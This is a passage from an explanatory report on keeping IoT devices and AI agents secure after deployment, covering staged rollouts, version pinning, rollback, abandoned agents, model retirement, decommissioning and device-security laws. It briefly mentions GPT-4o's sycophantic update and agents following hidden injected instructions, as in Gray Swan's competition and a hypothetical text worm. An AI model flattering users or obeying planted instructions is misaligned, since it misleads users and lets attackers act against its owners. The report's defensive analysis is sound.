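For a 95% chance, n has to be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. The table applies this to a trial of 100 agents from a fleet of 10,000, with each agent doing 20 jobs a day.

| Failure rate p | Jobs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Time with 100 agents | Failures a day if all 10,000 agents have the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | A few hours | 2,000 |
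| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1.5 days | 200 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 15 days | 20 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 150 days | 2 |

With 1,000 agents, each time in the table would be a tenth as long. An operator can therefore test an update on 100 agents for a day or two, then on 1,000 for another day or two, and then update the rest. Starting small also limits the damage. If people take two days to recognise a 0.1% fault, 100 agents will have failed about four times, compared with 400 times for the whole fleet.

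These numbers are optimistic, partly because they assume that somebody recognises every failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, finding a 0.1% fault takes about 30,000 jobs instead of 3,000. A larger trial of GPT-4o would not have helped much, because the sycophancy was common and OpenAI was measuring something else.

They also assume that the old version never failed in the same way. Suppose the assistant already misfiled 1% of invoices, and the update raises this to 1.1%. The operator then can't learn anything from a single misfiled invoice, and has to compare updated agents with a group still on the old version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 163,000 jobs in each group. That would take 100 agents more than 80 days.

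Finally, some faults depend on conditions that a trial may not include. Even a trial of 20,000 jobs will miss a payroll error if it ends before payday. The Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test without a long pause would miss it. Operators can deliberately include some of these conditions, for example by replaying last month's payroll or leaving sessions open overnight.

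A smaller test may be enough to forecast very rare faults. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce a particular unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, and the researchers used this to predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. At that ratio, a trial of 3,000 jobs could forecast behaviour across three million. However, the testers have to know which behaviour they are looking for, and the test requests have to resemble the real ones.

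### When is a trial too slow?

Trying a security update on a small part of the fleet first leaves most agents without it until the trial ends. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly attackers are exploiting the flaw it fixes and how likely the update is to break something.

The operator of a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 agents could test an update on 100 of them for three days before sending it to the rest. If attackers compromise 0.1% of unpatched agents a day, they would compromise about 30 during the trial. If the update also has a 1% chance of breaking every agent that installs it, sending it to the whole fleet at once would break 100 agents on average, while testing it first would reduce this to one. The trial would therefore prevent 99 breakdowns on average but allow about 30 compromises, so it is worthwhile unless a compromise does more than about three times as much harm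 as a breakdown. If attackers are already compromising 2% of unpatched agents a day, they would compromise about 580 during the trial, and the operator should not run it.

OpenClaw's January fix was quite urgent because, as Techzine reported, exploit code for the flaws was public. The University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread attacks when it published its notice, but owners had little reason to wait for such attacks before updating.

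Even an urgent update can have a short trial. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers soon after they loaded it, so an hour on 1% of them would have revealed the fault and spared nearly all the rest. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send such files in stages, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (August 2024) reported that the company had added further stages and checks. A new model needs a longer trial than a small correction to the framework, because a change in an agent's judgement may take days to show, while a crash appears within minutes. During a trial, the operator can protect the unpatched agents by withdrawing the permission that the flaw exploits.

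Security fixes are easier to deploy quickly when each is released separately. An owner who has to accept a new model to get a fix may reasonably delay both. *AI Assurance* treats changing the model and its instructions at the same time as the riskiest kind of change, and recommends testing each alone before testing them together. The GPT-4o update, which combined several changes that each looked promising alone, supports the combined test in particular.

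### Who may keep an old version?

Pinning means staying on a chosen version until the owner decides to move. It protects the owner from unexpected changes, but it also blocks fixes, and it covers only the pinned component. CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its main program, but this did not protect them in July 2024, because the faulty file came through a separate channel that they could not delay. Similarly, an accounting firm that pins OpenClaw may still receive a changed model or plugin, or new instructions from a website.

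A hosted model is the hardest component to keep at a fixed version, because its provider runs it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that providers can change weights, safety rules and the surrounding systems without changing the address customers use. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in formatting could account for part of the fall, because the measure depends on the exact form of the answer. But a formatting change can disrupt a program that runs the model's output automatically as much as a worse answer can.

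Some providers offer dated model versions that are supposed to stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a case in which one may have changed. The researchers used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 to judge other models' work. An effect they were measuring appeared clearly across eight runs in May 2026 but in none of the eight runs in June, with the same procedure and version name. They regard a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but a change in the service that runs the model might also explain it. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to repeat a few standard tests every week even when nothing has officially changed.

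*Test Before You Deploy* proposes an automatic gate that runs the customer's own tests on each model update and blocks the new version if it falls below a set standard. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available in the meantime. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent as soon as its model changes, until it passes a new round of checks. That may suit an agent that approves loans, but if a provider updated its model on the 29th, the accounting firm would have to prepare the payroll by hand. The rule also does nothing about changes that the provider doesn't announce.

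Agent software is easier to pin to a chosen version. *How to Check and Update Your Claude Code Version*, a guide from Fast.io, describes a "stable" channel for Claude Code that runs about a week behind the newest release and skips releases with major faults. A week's delay would probably have spared its users the line about shorter messages, which Anthropic removed after four days. The delay might not have helped with the other two changes, which lasted longer. Since June 2026, an organisation can also require its staff to use an approved range of versions, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026).

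An approved range of versions seems better than a single fixed version, because its lower limit can exclude versions with known serious flaws. Whoever pins software has to read the advisories and move that limit. A large company can employ someone to do this, but a small accounting firm almost certainly can't when there are nearly six OpenClaw advisories a day. The small firm would be safer with automatic updates after a short delay. A pin also needs an end date, or the firm will eventually be running a product that no longer receives fixes.

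### Signatures and rollback

A digital signature lets a device check that an update came from the holder of a particular private key and that nobody has altered it since. The maker has to keep the key away from the server that distributes updates, and the device has to reject any update without a valid signature. With both in place, Aisuru's operators could not have infected Totolink's routers just by taking over the update server.

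An update can have a valid signature and still be unsafe. CyberInsider reports that Amazon published the malicious version of Amazon Q as a signed release. Cline now adds a signed record to each release that identifies its source code and build process. If users had been able to check for such a record in February, they could have rejected the unauthorised version of Cline, which did not come from Cline's normal process. This check would not have caught Amazon's bad release, because the intruder's material was already in the official source code.

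| Incident | Where the intruder got in | Would a signed record of origin have stopped it? | Would a 24-hour delay have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totolink, 2025 | The update server | Yes, if the routers checked it | Unclear, as the length of the break-in is unknown |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | The source code | No | No, as the version was available for about two days |
| Cline, 2026 | The publishing account | Yes, if users' computers checked it | Yes, as Cline replaced the version after eight hours |

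When these checks fail, the operator can roll back to the previous version. This requires a copy of the old version and a way to decide when to use it. Deno's *Auto-update*, the documentation for a tool that packages desktop programs, describes a program that automatically goes back to the old version if the new one fails to start. OpenClaw keeps the old version running while it checks the new one. Both methods catch an update that doesn't start, but not one that starts normally and gives worse answers, so an agent's operator also needs a rule based on test results, such as rolling back if the share of misfiled invoices doubles.

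A rollback works only if the old version can still read the agent's data. OpenClaw's updater converts settings to a new format when necessary, and an older version may not be able to read that format, so an owner should back up the settings and memory before each update. Rolling back also restores any flaws that the new version fixed. Because an old version still has a valid signature, the updater needs a separate list of versions that are too dangerous to reinstall.

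Rolling back an update does not undo what the agent did while running it. If the accounting firm's assistant ran a faulty update for four days, someone has to check the invoices it filed and the messages it sent then, and clean its memory as they would after a compromise.

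## What should happen to agents that nobody maintains?

Staged rollouts and rollbacks help only while somebody still writes updates and somebody else installs them. Many IoT devices keep running for years after both have stopped, with known flaws that are never patched.

### How a device becomes permanently vulnerable

Boa is a small web server that displays the login page on many cameras and routers. Its developers abandoned it in 2005. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 hosts that still reported running it, including over 82,000 with a Wi-Fi camera.

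Many of the companies that sell these devices may not know that Boa is in them. A chip maker such as Realtek supplies its chips with a software development kit, a bundle of drivers and ready-made programs, and the device maker adds its own software and brand before shipping the product. Microsoft's *Vulnerable SDK components lead to supply chain risks* (2022) traced Boa to such kits. About 19,900 of the hosts Censys found also presented a certificate issued by Realtek, which fits this explanation, but they are only 4% of the total.

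An owner who installs every update may still have a vulnerable device. Realtek has fixed serious flaws in its kit, but according to Microsoft, some device makers may have left those fixes out of their firmware, and the fixes did not cover Boa's own flaws. The owner can't replace Boa either, because the firmware comes as one signed package. A signature check could have kept Aisuru's program off Totolink's routers, but it also blocks this kind of repair. Once the maker stops supporting the product, the owner's only remedy is to buy another.

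Microsoft came across Boa while investigating suspected intrusions into India's power grid. It concluded that Boa was running at every internet address the security company Recorded Future had linked to the attack. Attackers later used some of the same addresses to download a variant of Mirai.

Censys' records show a gradual decline in the number of Boa servers. Microsoft counted more than a million on the open internet in one week of 2022, but the two companies may count differently, so it is unclear whether the number has halved since then.

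A self-hosted agent is easier to repair than a camera because its owner can replace separate files, such as a plugin or a model, without the maker's permission. But someone has to know that a part needs replacing. An agent can go unmaintained when its owner forgets it, the maintainer of its framework or plugin leaves, its provider retires the model, or a web address or account it relies on passes to someone else.

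### Forgotten agents

The evidence on forgotten agents is mostly indirect. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced a model OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. Of the developers who made the change after the model shut down, only 9% did so within a week and 55% within three months. Some of these applications were probably not in use, but others failed for weeks before anyone repaired them.

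The study probably understates neglect, because developers who never came back left no code change to find. It also covers all kinds of applications, only about 13% of which used tools or agents. Those applications changed no faster than the rest.

Other evidence suggests that many parts of agent systems don't last long enough to be forgotten, whereas an infected camera may stay online for years. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 working tool servers on the public internet in July 2026. Between two of its measurements, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. But a server that disappears from a scan may only have moved or gone behind a router, and the keys it held may still work.

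### Frameworks and plugins without a maintainer

In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied 15 leading agent frameworks and found that popularity is a poor guide to who will maintain them. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, gained almost 112,000 stars on GitHub in one month of 2023 but attracted fewer than nine contributors for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for the LangChain framework. Across the frameworks, contributors left fastest in the 30 days after their first contribution.

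The researchers chose projects that were still prominent in early 2026, so their sample leaves out most frameworks that died. Even so, two of the 15, Microsoft's AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, already have a successor. Microsoft may keep fixing them for some time, but owners of agents built on either framework should plan to move. A company can also close a hosted product. OpenAI gave customers about six months' notice that its Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, would shut down on 30 November 2026.

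Plugins disappear sooner. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced them. Of the skills in the first collection, 7,353 (17.3%) pointed to source code that no longer existed. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern in the public registry for MCP tool servers in August 2026, when the registry's oldest entries were 11 months old. Of the 17,190 servers that listed a GitHub page for their code, 2,548, or about one in seven, listed one that no longer existed. An agent that installed one of these plugins earlier may still have a working copy, but the agent's owner has nowhere to look for a fix.

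The evidence that unmaintained plugins are more dangerous is weaker. Kraishan ran an automatic scanner over the code and found that servers from formally archived projects had about 1.5 times the odds of a serious warning. The uncertainty is wide (1.05 to 2.21), and only 56% of the warnings Kraishan checked by hand were correct. Servers without an update in the past 180 days were no worse than the others. But the typical project had been updated 16 days before the count, so few had been neglected for long. By comparison, Boa had been out of development for 17 years when Microsoft found it on a million devices.

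### Names that pass to strangers

Some marketplaces link to skills on their authors' GitHub pages instead of storing them. If an author gives up the account name, a stranger may be able to claim it and offer a different skill at the same address. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned projects open to this kind of takeover. Where download figures were available, the median was 25, but one skill had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody else could take them, and warned the marketplaces.

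These figures measure how many skills were open to takeover, not how often takeovers happen. ClawHub largely avoids takeovers through authors' lapsed accounts by storing its own copy of each skill, though the ClawHavoc campaign showed that it had other problems.

Tool servers can change hands less visibly. Kraishan found 370 servers that kept their registry name but moved to a different web host. Most had probably just changed hosting companies. But an agent that already uses such a server isn't notified of the move, and neither the agent nor the registry can tell a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan suggests that the agent's software should remember the original host and ask the owner before accepting a new one.

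### When a provider retires the model

A provider that retires a hosted model stops or changes every agent that calls it, including agents whose owners have forgotten them. Notice periods vary by provider. The minimums below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, and the documentation of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models from several developers. For Google, the table lists two recent cases from its release notes.

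| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models and three for specialised ones, but possibly only two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Google | 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 18 days for a preview agent | Some fail, and Google sends others to a newer model |
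| DigitalOcean | 14 days | They fail |

Actual notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. OpenAI's list shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Companies that resell a model also set their own retirement dates. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant about four weeks' notice that they would lose both models on 31 July, although Google was still serving Gemini 2.5 Pro in September.

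Retiring a model can also undo an operator's security choices. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in Gray Swan's competition, and Anthropic will retire it on 22 January 2027. An operator who chose it for its resistance to hidden instructions will have to test the replacement from the beginning.

When Google redirects a retired model's requests, the agent keeps running, but on a model its owner did not choose. On 8 October 2026, Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists the same treatment for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 December, with a warning about changes that could break existing programs.

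### Do owners move in time?

In Kim's study, an estimated 82% of the changes away from retired models came after the shutdown date, typically by more than a month. Two people who checked a sample of these late changes classed only 40% as repairs to a working product. Most of the others were planned changes that mentioned no fault, so the 82% figure is not the share of applications that broke.

Longer notice seems to help. For three older Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, at least 86% of changes came late, compared with about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late change by 60 to 65%. But moving off the OpenAI service required rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan, and 97% of changes came late for another OpenAI model with six months' notice. Experience with earlier retirements did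 not help much. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of changes came late both the first time and afterwards.

When a model is retired, the application that uses it may hide the error, as happened in about 8% of the genuine cases that the two people checked. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Backup models can fail too. In June 2026 a developer wrote in *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a post on Google's forum, that two of the system's backup models had also been retired.

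### Is a forced end of life good for security?

When a provider retires an agent's model without replacing it, the agent can no longer act on hidden instructions, and its failure may remind somebody that it exists. Camera makers rarely have a similar way to stop old products. If the provider instead redirects requests to another model, an owner who depends on the agent avoids an outage, but a forgotten agent keeps running indefinitely on a model that nobody has tested with its tools. For agents that can spend money or send messages, shutting off the old model after long notice seems safer than redirecting requests.

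Model retirement is a poor substitute for maintenance, however. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, so the retirement date doesn't depend on whether a particular agent is safe. Retirement also leaves the agent's framework, plugins and keys in place, and a framework that supports several providers may switch to another model.

Nobody can retire a downloaded model, so its owner can run the same version for as long as the hardware lasts. This suits researchers who need to repeat an experiment and businesses that can't tolerate a changed model, but the version also keeps its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model, and an agent running that version in five years may still be vulnerable to them. Its owner can install a newer model at any time, which a camera owner can't do with Boa, but an agent without an attentive owner will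 keep running the old one.

Customers still face a retirement date when a cloud company hosts a downloadable model. DigitalOcean's retirement policy, for example, covers Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. After the company stops hosting an old version, a customer who needs it can still run it on another host or their own machine.

### Decommissioning a purchasing agent

Decommissioning an agent means taking it out of service and revoking all its access. Suppose the accounting firm rents a server for a second agent, which orders office supplies. The agent has its own mailbox, a key to the cloud service that runs its model, and a scheduled job that starts it every Monday. One plugin compares prices, and another places orders through the firm's account with a supplier. A memory store holds past conversations and the firm's preferences. Later, the firm decides to go back to ordering by hand,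 and the office manager switches the program off.

| Part | What stays live | Who can close it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | It still receives mail, and old logins and forwarding rules still work | The firm's mail administrator | Try the old login, and inspect the forwarding rules |
| Cloud key | Anyone with a copy can use it at the firm's expense | The holder of the firm's cloud account | Confirm that the service refuses the key |
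| Scheduled job | It may start the agent again next Monday | Whoever manages the server | Look at the server's records after the next Monday |
| Price plugin | Its files stay on the server | Whoever manages the server | Confirm that the files are gone |
| Ordering plugin | The supplier still accepts its orders | The holder of the supplier account | Look for the plugin in the supplier's list of connected programs |
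| Memory store | The data stay on the server and in backups | The firm and its backup company | Search the server, and confirm when the last backup expires |

The firm can begin with the people who use the agent, because it doesn't have to revoke the keys within minutes as it would after a compromise. The office manager should find any unfinished orders and tell suppliers whom to contact. The firm can then cancel the scheduled job, stop the program, revoke the agent's access and remove the plugins. It should delete the agent's memory last, after copying any order records it needs for its accounts.

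Inactivity is weak evidence that a key no longer works. A copied key that someone uses once a month will show no activity for weeks, so it is better to try the key and confirm that the service refuses it. Before revoking a key, the firm should also check whether an employee has connected another program to it. On Anthropic's service, for example, a customer can export a record of usage for each key and model.

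The agent's memory may be stored in several places. Wang and colleagues describe OpenClaw agents that keep recent conversations in one database and long-term knowledge in another, so deleting one can leave the other behind. If the agent ever stored a password in its notes, the backups may contain it too, and the firm should change that password without waiting for the backups to expire.

The firm should keep the mailbox open and have an employee read it for perhaps a year, because suppliers may still send invoices to it. The firm should also keep paying for the web domain behind the address. A stranger who took over either one could often reset the passwords of accounts registered with that address.

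All this is much easier if the firm records each of the agent's access rights when setting it up, because the person who installed it may have left by the time the firm shuts it down. Kim points out that retirement notices go to the email address of whoever created the key, who may be a contractor. Notices sent to a shared office address would at least reach someone who still works there.

### Should access expire by default?

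The firm could also have the agent's access end unless somebody renews it. A credential can have an expiry date, after which the issuing service refuses it. An operator can also shut down an agent if nobody confirms within a set period that they still need it.

Both methods work when nobody remembers the agent. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials inside published skills, where anyone could copy them. If each had been valid for only 90 days, it would have stopped working even if its owner never discovered the mistake.

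The hard part is choosing how often to require renewal. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents, owners abandon agents at random times between renewals, and owners who still need their agents miss 1% of renewals.

| Renewal period | Average time an abandoned agent keeps its access | Agents disabled by mistake in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | About 1,200 |
| 90 days | 45 days | About 400 |
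| One year | About six months | About 100 |

The 1% figure may be far too low. Most developers in Kim's study missed deadlines they knew or could have known about at least two months ahead. Renewing a key is easier than replacing a model, though, because it takes a few clicks, while replacing a model usually means editing code.

A person has to renew the agent's key. If the agent can renew it, the key will never expire, even if the owner lost interest long ago. Recent activity doesn't prove that anyone needs the agent, because the purchasing agent would be active every Monday even if nobody had wanted its orders for a year.

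Disabling an agent by mistake can do harm. In the week after each of three Claude models shut down, Kim counted 25 times as many repairs as in a normal week, and most of the late repairs took much longer than a week. Some of the harm is personal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* acknowledges that many people value their experience with a particular model for its own sake.

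Operators can reduce the harm by withdrawing access in steps. The purchasing agent might first lose its permission to place orders, then its permission to send email, and finally its model, with its memory kept for a few months in case somebody objects. Warnings should appear where the agent's users will see them, such as at the top of its weekly order summary. Kim recommends that model providers put warnings in their responses to the running program instead of relying on email. Closing the service to new users also helps, because it keeps them from starting to depend on it in its last weeks. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes blocking new access a month before a model retires.

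The expiry date should be firm, because people may ignore a date they expect to be postponed. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Kim found that developers stopped using it at a nearly constant rate, with no rush before the original or the new date. The steady rate may have other causes, such as Google shutting the model down gradually.

Automatic shutdown suits the purchasing agent because a mistaken shutdown would only delay an order of printer paper, while a forgotten agent with access to the supplier account could run up large bills. If nobody renews the access of an agent that prepares payroll or monitors patients, the operator should instead contact a named substitute and keep the agent running until a person has taken over its work. The operator accepts some risk from the neglected agent, but only for a short time and while somebody is looking into it.

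Expiring credentials also work against agents that run on downloaded models, because mail services, banks and suppliers issue the keys those agents need. However, an agent with no valid keys may still be able to run commands on its computer and use its internet connection, which is all an intruder needed from a camera. If the purchasing agent is on a rented server, the hosting company will eventually switch it off after the firm stops paying, but a forgotten agent on an old office computer can keep running until someone unplugs it.

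## Who has to secure devices and agents after they are deployed?

The people who could unplug the forgotten office computer, or who could have replaced the cameras that Mirai infected, often lose little if they don't. When a botnet of cameras takes down a website, it harms the website's owner and visitors. The cameras' maker has already been paid, and the cameras still work for the people who own them.

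### Who pays for the cleanup?

Internet providers are well placed to clean up infected devices because they know who their customers are. Çetin and colleagues found that nearly 88% of Mirai-infected addresses belonged to consumer broadband providers. Quarantine worked well in their trial, but they doubted that many providers would adopt it, because providers have little incentive to pay for it.

The provider in the trial handled many calls and messages. The researchers collected 521 support tickets in less than a year, in a study of 343 subscribers. Sometimes the quarantine system was full, so the provider sent only an email. It never quarantined business customers, mobile customers or customers of its cheaper brand.

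When an internet provider cleans its customers' infected devices, most of the benefit goes to other people. If its customers own 20,000 of a botnet's million devices, cleaning all of them shrinks the botnet's attacks by about 2%, and the victims are mostly on other networks. A provider has a stronger reason to act when attack traffic fills its own network, but it can solve that problem by filtering the traffic and leaving the devices infected.

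Makers have little reason to act either. Censys points out that once a chip works in several product lines, nobody gains much by revisiting the old software supplied with it.

### Who is harmed when an agent is hijacked?

The owner of a hijacked agent often suffers directly. An intruder may steal the owner's keys, read their private files, run up a computing bill or send their money to the wrong account. Agent owners therefore have a stronger reason to care about security than the family with the camera.

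So far, the risk to their own files has not been enough to make all owners secure their agents. Thousands of people exposed their OpenClaw control panels or went without the January fix, and many probably did not know. Owners also can't make a model better at recognising hidden instructions, however much they stand to lose.

A hijacking can harm other people too. The accounting firm's assistant holds clients' tax records, and a text worm would use it to reach the firm's suppliers. Suppose a safer setup costs the firm $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a hijacking from 2% to 1%. If a hijacking does $500,000 of harm in total, the setup prevents $5,000 of expected harm a year, which is well above its cost. But if only $100,000 of that harm falls on the firm, the setup saves the firm an expected $1,000 a year, so the firm has a financial reason not to buy it.

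Making the firm compensate its clients would correct this, but only if the firm could pay. A small business facing a $400,000 claim might close instead. Insurance would help, and an insurer could require the safer setup.

The law may also let victims claim compensation from the maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer liable for failing to supply a security update. It covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but a stolen payment or a leaked tax record alone is not enough for a claim. Only individuals can claim, so the accounting firm could not. The directive also exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

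### What device laws require

The UK's rules have been in force since 29 April 2024 and ban the kind of password that Mirai relied on. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, including shops. The details are in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), a set of regulations with three main requirements for manufacturers:

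- Each unit must have its own password, or the user must choose one. Makers can't use simple sequences such as "password1" and "password2", or passwords that a stranger could work out from public information.
- The maker must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state when people who report one will get a reply and further news.
- The maker must publish the date until which the product will receive security updates.

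The regulations set no minimum support period, but a maker can't shorten the period after publishing it. A camera with six months of updates could be legal if the maker announced this.

The password rule has gaps as well. It governs passwords, so it does not clearly cover the diagnostic feature that left Kimwolf's TV boxes open. It also exempts cryptographic keys, so it would probably have allowed Unitree to put the same key in every robot.

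California's connected-device law, in force since 1 January 2020, is broader but vaguer. It requires "reasonable" security features suited to the device. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, either a unique password or making the user set up a new login before first use counts as reasonable. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so the victim of a botnet can't use it to sue a camera maker.

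US federal law mostly doesn't regulate the security of consumer devices. Under the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, NIST writes standards for federal agencies' use of IoT devices, and since December 2022 agencies generally can't buy a device that would prevent them from meeting those standards. A maker that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the act. The Federal Communications Commission has created a security label for consumer devices, but the label is voluntary, as Censys notes, and the makers of the worst devices are unlikely to apply.

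The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the most demanding of these laws. It covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, the first major duty under the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Before then, companies shared such information mainly through voluntary arrangements, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). NCSC Ireland's government summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, states that "all entities" must report, but the duty is on manufacturers, so a family with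 an infected camera does not have to report it.

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Where possible, they must supply security fixes separately from new features, so owners would not have to accept a new model to get a fix. Products already on the market by that date fall only under the reporting duty unless somebody substantially modifies them later, so the other duties will do little to secure cameras already in people's homes.

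### Have the rules changed anything?

The best evidence comes from a yearly survey of whether device makers offer a way to report security flaws. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) covers 491 makers of popular devices worldwide.

| Year | Makers with a contact for reporting flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
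| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The largest rise came in 2024, the year the UK rules took effect, and some makers mention the UK act in their policies, so the law probably caused part of the rise. But the list of makers changes every year, and the fall in 2023 came from a large expansion of the list, so the size of the 2024 rise is uncertain.

The researchers also looked at up to 15 of the most popular device makers at each of 15 retailers. At three British retailers, all of these makers had a contact. At each retailer outside Britain, more than 60% did. The law may therefore matter most for well-known brands sold by large shops, because these brands have a reputation to protect and are easy for a regulator to find.

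Only 16 of the 68 makers added to the list in 2025 (about 24%) had a contact for reporting flaws, compared with 43% of those already on it. Of all the makers, 27.7% had a contact and said when they would respond, as the UK rules require. Even a maker with a contact may not fix the flaws that people report.

There seems to be no comparable evidence that any of these laws has reduced infections. The number of devices exposing the feature that Kimwolf used has recovered since the March takedown, and Censys also found more than 17,000 internet-facing IoT devices that can automatically open a home router to outside connections. These worldwide counts show how little a law on new products does about old ones, but they don't show that the rules failed, because they include devices sold before the rules began.

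There has been little public enforcement of the UK's device security rules. OPSS, the product regulator, listed five formal actions for October 2025 to March 2026, none of them under those rules. The closest was against the seller of a network cable, over the cable's fire rating. OPSS may have persuaded some device makers to comply without a formal notice. In its guidance page, *Regulations*, the government promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is.

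The government must publish its first review of the rules by April 2029. It has started an interim review, and TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) announced a meeting in August where companies could tell officials how the rules were working.

### Do these laws reach AI agents?

Lawmakers wrote these laws mostly with physical devices in mind. The table shows how the laws likely apply to an agent that a company sells as a download, an agent that a company hosts, and a free framework such as OpenClaw. No court appears to have decided any of these questions.

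| Law | Downloaded agent | Hosted agent service | Free open-source framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK rules | Probably only if it belongs to a covered device | Only as part of a covered device | Probably only if it belongs to a covered device |
| California's law | No | No | No |
| US act of 2020 | No | No | No |
| US label | No | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Only as a necessary part of a covered product | Lighter duties for a supporting organisation, none for a hobbyist |

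In the UK, the answer depends on what counts as a "product". The act covers any product that can connect to the internet, but does not define "product". The government's official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, describe related software as something the rules may cover "in addition to a physical device", which suggests that a product must include a physical device. The regulations also exclude desktop and laptop computers. The rules therefore probably don't cover OpenClaw on the accounting firm's office computer, because OpenClaw is only software and the computer it runs on is excluded.

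If a company sold a home speaker with an agent already installed, the rules would cover the speaker and that software. If the speaker relied on a hosted agent, the maker would have to provide a contact for reporting flaws in that agent too. But the password rule exempts the keys that programs use to connect to each other, so the maker could give every speaker's agent the same key.

The UK act can apply to free products, because "supply" includes gifts made in the course of business, and "business" includes the activities of a charity. It does not cover a free framework, because that is software without a device. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* suggests that Britain could later extend the rules to standalone software, though this is a prediction.

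The American laws are clearer. California's law covers physical objects with an internet or Bluetooth address, and does not make the manufacturer responsible for unrelated software that a user adds. The 2020 act covers devices that sense or act on the physical world, and excludes conventional computers. The label is for wireless consumer devices.

The EU act covers software sold without a device. A company that sells a downloadable agent in the EU already has to report exploited flaws, and will have to meet the other requirements from December 2027. The act also covers a hosted service that is the remote part of a product, if the product can't do its job without that service. It would therefore cover a hosted agent that its maker's phone app depends on, but probably not an agent that customers use only through a web browser. It probably also excludes a model company that only answers requests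 from somebody else's framework.

The act creates a category called the open-source software steward for organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. OpenClaw's foundation, which has full-time staff, appears to be one. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited flaws, but can't be fined. These duties begin in December 2027, so *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes stewards as using the reporting system "once applicable". A company that sells its own product built on OpenClaw is an ordinary manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product.

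The EU act is hard to apply to prompt injection. Every model in Gray Swan's competition followed some hidden instructions, so a strict reading of the ban on known exploitable flaws could keep every agent that reads email off the market. A loose reading would excuse makers from doing anything about agents' most important weakness. Because the act ties its requirements to an assessment of the product's risks, regulators could instead ask whether the maker has limited what a misled agent can do.

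The accounting firm has no duties under any of these laws when it installs an agent for its own use.

### What official guidance recommends

Governments have so far mainly issued advice on agents. The fullest example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

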